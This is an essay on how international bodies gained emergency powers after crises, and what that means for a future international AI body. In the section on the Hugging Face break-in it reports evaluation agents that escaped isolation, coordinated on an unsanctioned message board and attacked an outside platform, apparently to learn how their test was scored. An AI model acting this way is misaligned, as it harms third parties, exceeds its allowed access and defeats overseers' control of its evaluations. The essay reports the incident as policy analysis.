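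The UN Security Council's powers grew after the attacks of September 2001. Within three weeks, and without public debate, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but now it was making general law with no end date, drawing on a 1999 treaty that most states had not ratified. The deputy ambassador of Colombia, which then held a seat on the Council, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

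During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, WHO officials went beyond their mandate on their own initiative. The rules let them publish information about an outbreak only if the affected government approved. They nevertheless warned travellers against non-essential visits to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, then extended the warnings to other places, including parts of Canada, and publicly criticized China's handling of the disease.

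The European Central Bank was set up by treaty to keep prices stable, but in the euro crisis it also began supporting governments in debt. With the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund, it negotiated the terms of loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland. The governments that were paying, led by Germany, wanted those terms, which covered labour law, education and health care.

In all three cases the new powers outlasted the emergency. The strongest members usually benefit from such powers and can block attempts to remove them, and each use becomes a precedent for the next. The Security Council made general law again in 2004, 2014 and 2017. The WHO's members wrote its emergency role into their health regulations in 2005.

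Members sometimes take emergency powers back. E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, in which Kreuder-Sonnen summarizes a later book, contrasts the UN Security Council's law-making with its list of terrorism suspects. The Council imposed severe sanctions on the listed people, who had no court to appeal to. Human rights groups, some governments and many lawyers objected, and in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measures that enforced the sanctions. The Council gradually gave way, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The United States and most other permanent members had wanted to keep both powers, so their influence cannot explain why only the law-making power survived intact.

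Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers last when their defenders can still persuade people that they are proportionate. That is easier while the danger feels real, when the measures seem to have worked, and when they burden governments rather than individuals whose rights almost everyone recognizes. The WHO's success against SARS helped it keep its new role. A backlash against its handling of the 2009 swine flu pandemic later led members to restrict its authority.

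These cases show that leaps happen and can last, but not how often they happen, because Kreuder-Sonnen chose the cases as examples of leaps. Kreuder-Sonnen also acknowledges that many crises produce none. The closest thing to a rate is still Debre and Dijkstra's 24% for the early Covid-19 pandemic, which includes much milder changes.

### Terrorist money in fifty days

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. The G7 governments created it in July 1989 through a short paragraph on drugs in a summit declaration, and it has no founding treaty, according to Oxford Public International Law's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015). Its members first widened its task without a crisis. In 1996 they extended it from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes, according to *FATF*, a page by Belgium's financial intelligence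 unit, CTIF-CFI.

The next change was much faster. In October 2001 the G7 asked the FATF to hold an emergency meeting, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US State Department service. At the meeting the American treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, told the delegates they were "uniquely positioned" to take on terrorist finance, according to the US Treasury. On 31 October, fifty days after the September 11 attacks, the FATF announced that it had expanded its mission. Most of its eight new recommendations, reproduced in International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), concerned banks and criminal law, but the last was for governments to make sure that terrorists could not misuse charities and other non-profits. Members had until June 2002 to comply, and countries that did nothing faced possible "counter-measures".

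FATF's executive secretary, Rick McDonell, later reasoned in the organization's *Tackling terrorism financing* (2012) that terrorists and criminals generally move money by the same methods, so the same tools should work against both. Just Security's *Rethinking Risk* calls the combination "problematic from the start". A launderer's money comes from a crime, whereas a terrorist's may be a lawful donation that becomes criminal because of its purpose. Terrorist financing is therefore a new subject for banks, even if the paperwork is similar, because they have to guess what a customer will do with money instead of asking where it came from.

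The FATF decides by consensus, so in principle any of its 31 members could have stopped the expansion. All of them agreed to it, so for them it was not drift. Countries outside the group had a better complaint, because they had no vote but had to follow the standards or risk losing trade, aid and investment.

Nobody has reversed the change, and members have kept adding subjects, including the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. FATF's *Ministerial Declarations* (2024) lists corruption, virtual assets and environmental crime among its areas of work. In April 2026 ministers promised to use the whole system against fraud and pointed to scam centres and artificial intelligence, according to LatestLY's *FATF Ministers Reiterate Commitment to Tackle Illicit Finance Through Coordinated Action*. The main retreat came in 2016, when members dropped the standard's claim that non-profits are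 "particularly vulnerable" after years of complaints that governments were using the standard to restrict legitimate groups.

The FATF is a good precedent for an AI body that worked through standards and access to markets, because it can seriously harm a country's economy without a treaty or inspectors. It is a weaker precedent for a body that tested models itself.

### Naming the culprits in Syria

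In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its staff the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, its investigators had reported only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons. A separate team, run jointly with the UN, had named culprits since 2016, but Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

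The nerve agent attack in Salisbury followed in March 2018, and in April an attack in Douma, near Damascus, killed dozens of people. Britain and several other governments called a special session of the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24 on 27 June to move the job of naming culprits into the organization.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could do that job and that members would have to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention to transfer it. Supporters replied that the convention already required members to act against breaches. The choice of procedure mattered because a single vote against defeats an amendment, while an ordinary decision on a matter of substance needs only two thirds of the votes cast if members cannot reach consensus. This decision got 77%.

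Russia and Syria refused to cooperate with the new team but could not opt out of its findings. The decision itself limited the team to investigating past attacks in Syria and, if a government asked, helping to identify the attackers in a case on that government's own territory. It could not prosecute anyone. In April 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and a year later members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organization. Members have not revoked the team's power to identify attackers.

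This was a large increase in power, but the subject was still chemical weapons. Members of an AI body that only tested models could similarly ask its staff to determine which company or state was responsible for an AI-assisted attack. The majority avoided the amendment process by treating the change as an ordinary decision, which should worry anyone relying on a strict amendment clause. An AI treaty would need to say who decides whether a proposal is an amendment.

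### The WHO's misinformation clause

After Covid-19, the WHO's members gradually revised their International Health Regulations in a way that brought them close to regulating content. Governments put forward more than 300 proposals and negotiated for about two years. The World Health Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 1 June 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began.

An annex to the regulations lists the abilities that every state must develop and maintain to deal with outbreaks. The 2005 version did not mention risk communication, which means telling the public about a danger and how to avoid it, although the WHO's separate monitoring framework did. The amended annex adds "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation".

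The clause requires states to have some capacity to deal with false health claims. It does not define misinformation or require governments to remove posts or punish anyone, and it does not let the WHO order them to do so. A health ministry could comply by publishing accurate answers to common rumours. But "addressing" is vague, and a government that wanted to silence critics of its health policy could cite it. States also report to the WHO on how they carry out the regulations, so its officials have a reason to ask what each country does about false claims.

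The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said they opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the kind he believed had happened during the pandemic. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called their terminology "vague and broad". Their departments also said that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions, which is wrong, because the WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding. Rubio's complaint is fair when applied to the misinformation clause. Kennedy's is mainly a prediction of how officials and governments would use that clause.

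The objection procedure worked as intended in this case. Under the WHO's constitution, a change to the regulations binds every member that does not reject it in time, and the United States did so by letter. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September. A poorer country that depends on the WHO's help would find it harder to reject them.

### New powers or new subjects

| Crisis and body | What changed | New subject? | Did it last? |
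|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 attacks, Security Council | Made general law for all states | No | Yes |
| 2001 attacks, FATF | Set standards on terrorist finance | Yes | Yes, and members added more |
| SARS, WHO | Issued travel warnings without consent | No | Yes, in the 2005 regulations |
| Euro crisis, European Central Bank | Helped set terms on labour law and public services | Yes | Largely |
| Chemical attacks, OPCW | Named the attackers | No | Yes |
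| Covid-19, WHO | Required states to address false health claims | Partly | Yes, but the United States opted out |

A body drifts only when it moves into a new subject, so the Security Council, SARS and OPCW cases do not count, even though they angered the states concerned. The response to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident does not count either. Within five months, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted conventions on warning other countries and on emergency help, which bound only the states that joined them.

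In the two clearest cases of a body moving into a new subject, it already had a tool that powerful governments wanted to use for something else. The FATF could get banks to monitor their customers, and the European Central Bank had money that governments needed. An AI body's most useful tool would be the power to delay a training run or a release. Governments could use that power to demand almost anything from an AI company, including things unrelated to catastrophic risk.

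### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

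The break-in was a real loss of control, but it killed nobody and fell far short of the thresholds in California's law. A body whose treaty covered only completed catastrophes could have done nothing about it. To cover such incidents, drafters would have to include near misses, which would make the limits of the body's authority harder to define.

Many of the proposals that followed came during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes several. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests stayed close to what had gone wrong. The Paris declaration in November was also limited to loss of control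 and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons.

Others added to the list. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" and also warned about killer robots, which are dangerous even under their commanders' control. The Finnish-led call for control included fairer access to AI, Bengio added concentration of power, and the statement by CeSIA and its partners added manipulation and human rights.

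Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to require licences under which companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, and to halt recursive self-improvement. Both measures respond directly to the danger of losing control. He also wanted liability for AI companies "in general", criminal liability for executives whose systems cause "significant harm", and a ban from national markets for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Significant harm is a far lower bar than catastrophe and could include a costly fraud. He addressed these demands to national governments, but governments that adopted them would probably want an international body to make their rules match.

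The additions were mostly about markets, access and military use. None of these proposals came closer to speech than manipulation, which is unsurprising after a hack.

### What the next crisis might bring

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis may make global AI rules possible. They wrote for Chatham House, a British research institute, in March 2026, before the break-in. They say the United States and China put national advantage first, and that better-designed summits will not change that, but a crisis might, by making inaction more harmful than cooperation. They do not want a crisis, but they want governments to prepare for one, because unprepared governments will have to accept rules that others write.

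The financial crash of 2008 led to lasting international rules because it hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries could act immediately. Covid-19 was much less effective in producing such rules, because governments argued about the origin of the disease, distrusted the experts and blamed one another. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed its own cyber defences, but little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem.

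The Hugging Face break-in looks most like WannaCry so far. The damage was limited, technical experts could explain it, and no international body was responsible. By December 2026 it had helped to produce declarations but no binding international rules.

If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, an economic crisis is the kind most likely to produce strong global rules, and it is also the kind most likely to lead a new body to regulate markets. One of their scenarios is a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers that stops banks, hospitals and food distribution. Governments would want to know why so many services depended on so few companies. After 2008 they began to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and banks with high scores are supervised more closely and must hold more capital. A similar score for AI providers would have to account for how many customers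 each had and how easily those customers could switch, so the officials using it would be regulating a market.

A crisis over speech would probably have less effect on global rules. Wilkinson and colleagues also imagine a coup in which the plotters use automated propaganda and deepfakes of national leaders. Governments would disagree about who was behind it and which claims were false, much as they did over Covid-19, and the present American government would be very unlikely to let an international body decide. Any power over speech might also be easier to remove later. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers are most vulnerable when they override individual rights. Limits on speech do that more obviously than limits on what a company may sell.

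The exception would be false content that nearly caused a catastrophe. Suppose a fabricated video of a president announcing a missile launch led another nuclear power to put its forces on alert. The United States and China might agree within days to ban AI models from imitating heads of state. The ban would fit a mandate to prevent mass death, but it would also cover satire, and other leaders would soon ask for the same protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives each of the two governments a veto, but that would not stop a rule they both wanted.

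Chatham House mainly advises governments to prepare agreements before a crisis, in separate modules they can choose from, with red lines that trigger them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, which negotiators could finish quickly because a full American draft had existed for years. Ready-made texts would help those who want a narrow body, since governments in a hurry tend to use what is available. But if the modules include ones on disinformation and jobs, frightened governments could adopt them along with the rest.

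Wilkinson and colleagues would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to crises, and have governments define in advance what triggers emergency powers, under democratic control. They say less about how those powers would end. An expiry date would make them easier to end. In a body of 30 members that needs a two-thirds vote to repeal or renew a power, opponents need 20 votes to repeal a permanent power but only 11 to block the renewal of one that expires.

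Each new power should have an expiry date, not just the organization. The FATF had a temporary mandate for its first thirty years. Its members renewed it every time, added weapons proliferation at the 2012 renewal, and made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 (FATF 2019).
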